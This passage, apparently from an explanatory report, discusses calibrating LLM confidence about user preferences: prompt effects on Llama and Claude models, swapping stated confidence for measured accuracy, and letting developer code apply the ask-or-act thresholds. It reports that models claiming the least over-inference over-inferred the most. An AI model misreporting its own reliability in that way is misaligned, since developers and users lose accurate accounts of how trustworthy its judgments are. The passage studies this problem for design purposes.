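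Prompt wording also changed confidence in misleading ways. One prompt raised both the accuracy and the confidence of a Llama model on recommendations from Yelp. The same prompt raised a Claude model's accuracy to 91% but lowered its average confidence from 67 to 53. These results concern whether items exist, not whether a user will like them, but a developer can't assume that models judge preferences any better. A model whose confidence always stayed between 67% and 86% would ask the user about every guess if the cut-offs were 30% and 90%.

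If a model's stated confidence is consistently wrong, a developer can replace it with the model's measured accuracy. For example, if guesses about length with a stated confidence of 80% are right 65% of the time, the assistant should use 65%. This won't help if the stated confidence is the same for strong and weak evidence, because every guess would then be assigned the average accuracy. The developer would instead need to calculate the probability from observed choices, using the base rate and measured likelihood ratios. Asking the model to audit itself isn't a safe replacement, since the models that reported the least over-inference tended to over-infer the most.

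An accurate probability may still not affect the assistant's behaviour if the model that writes the answer has to apply the thresholds itself. In tests by Dey and colleagues, models often acted on preferences they could recognise as uncertain, but nearly always followed an instruction to use a particular strategy. The developer's software can therefore compare the probability with the thresholds and tell the model whether to use the default, ask the user or act on the preference.
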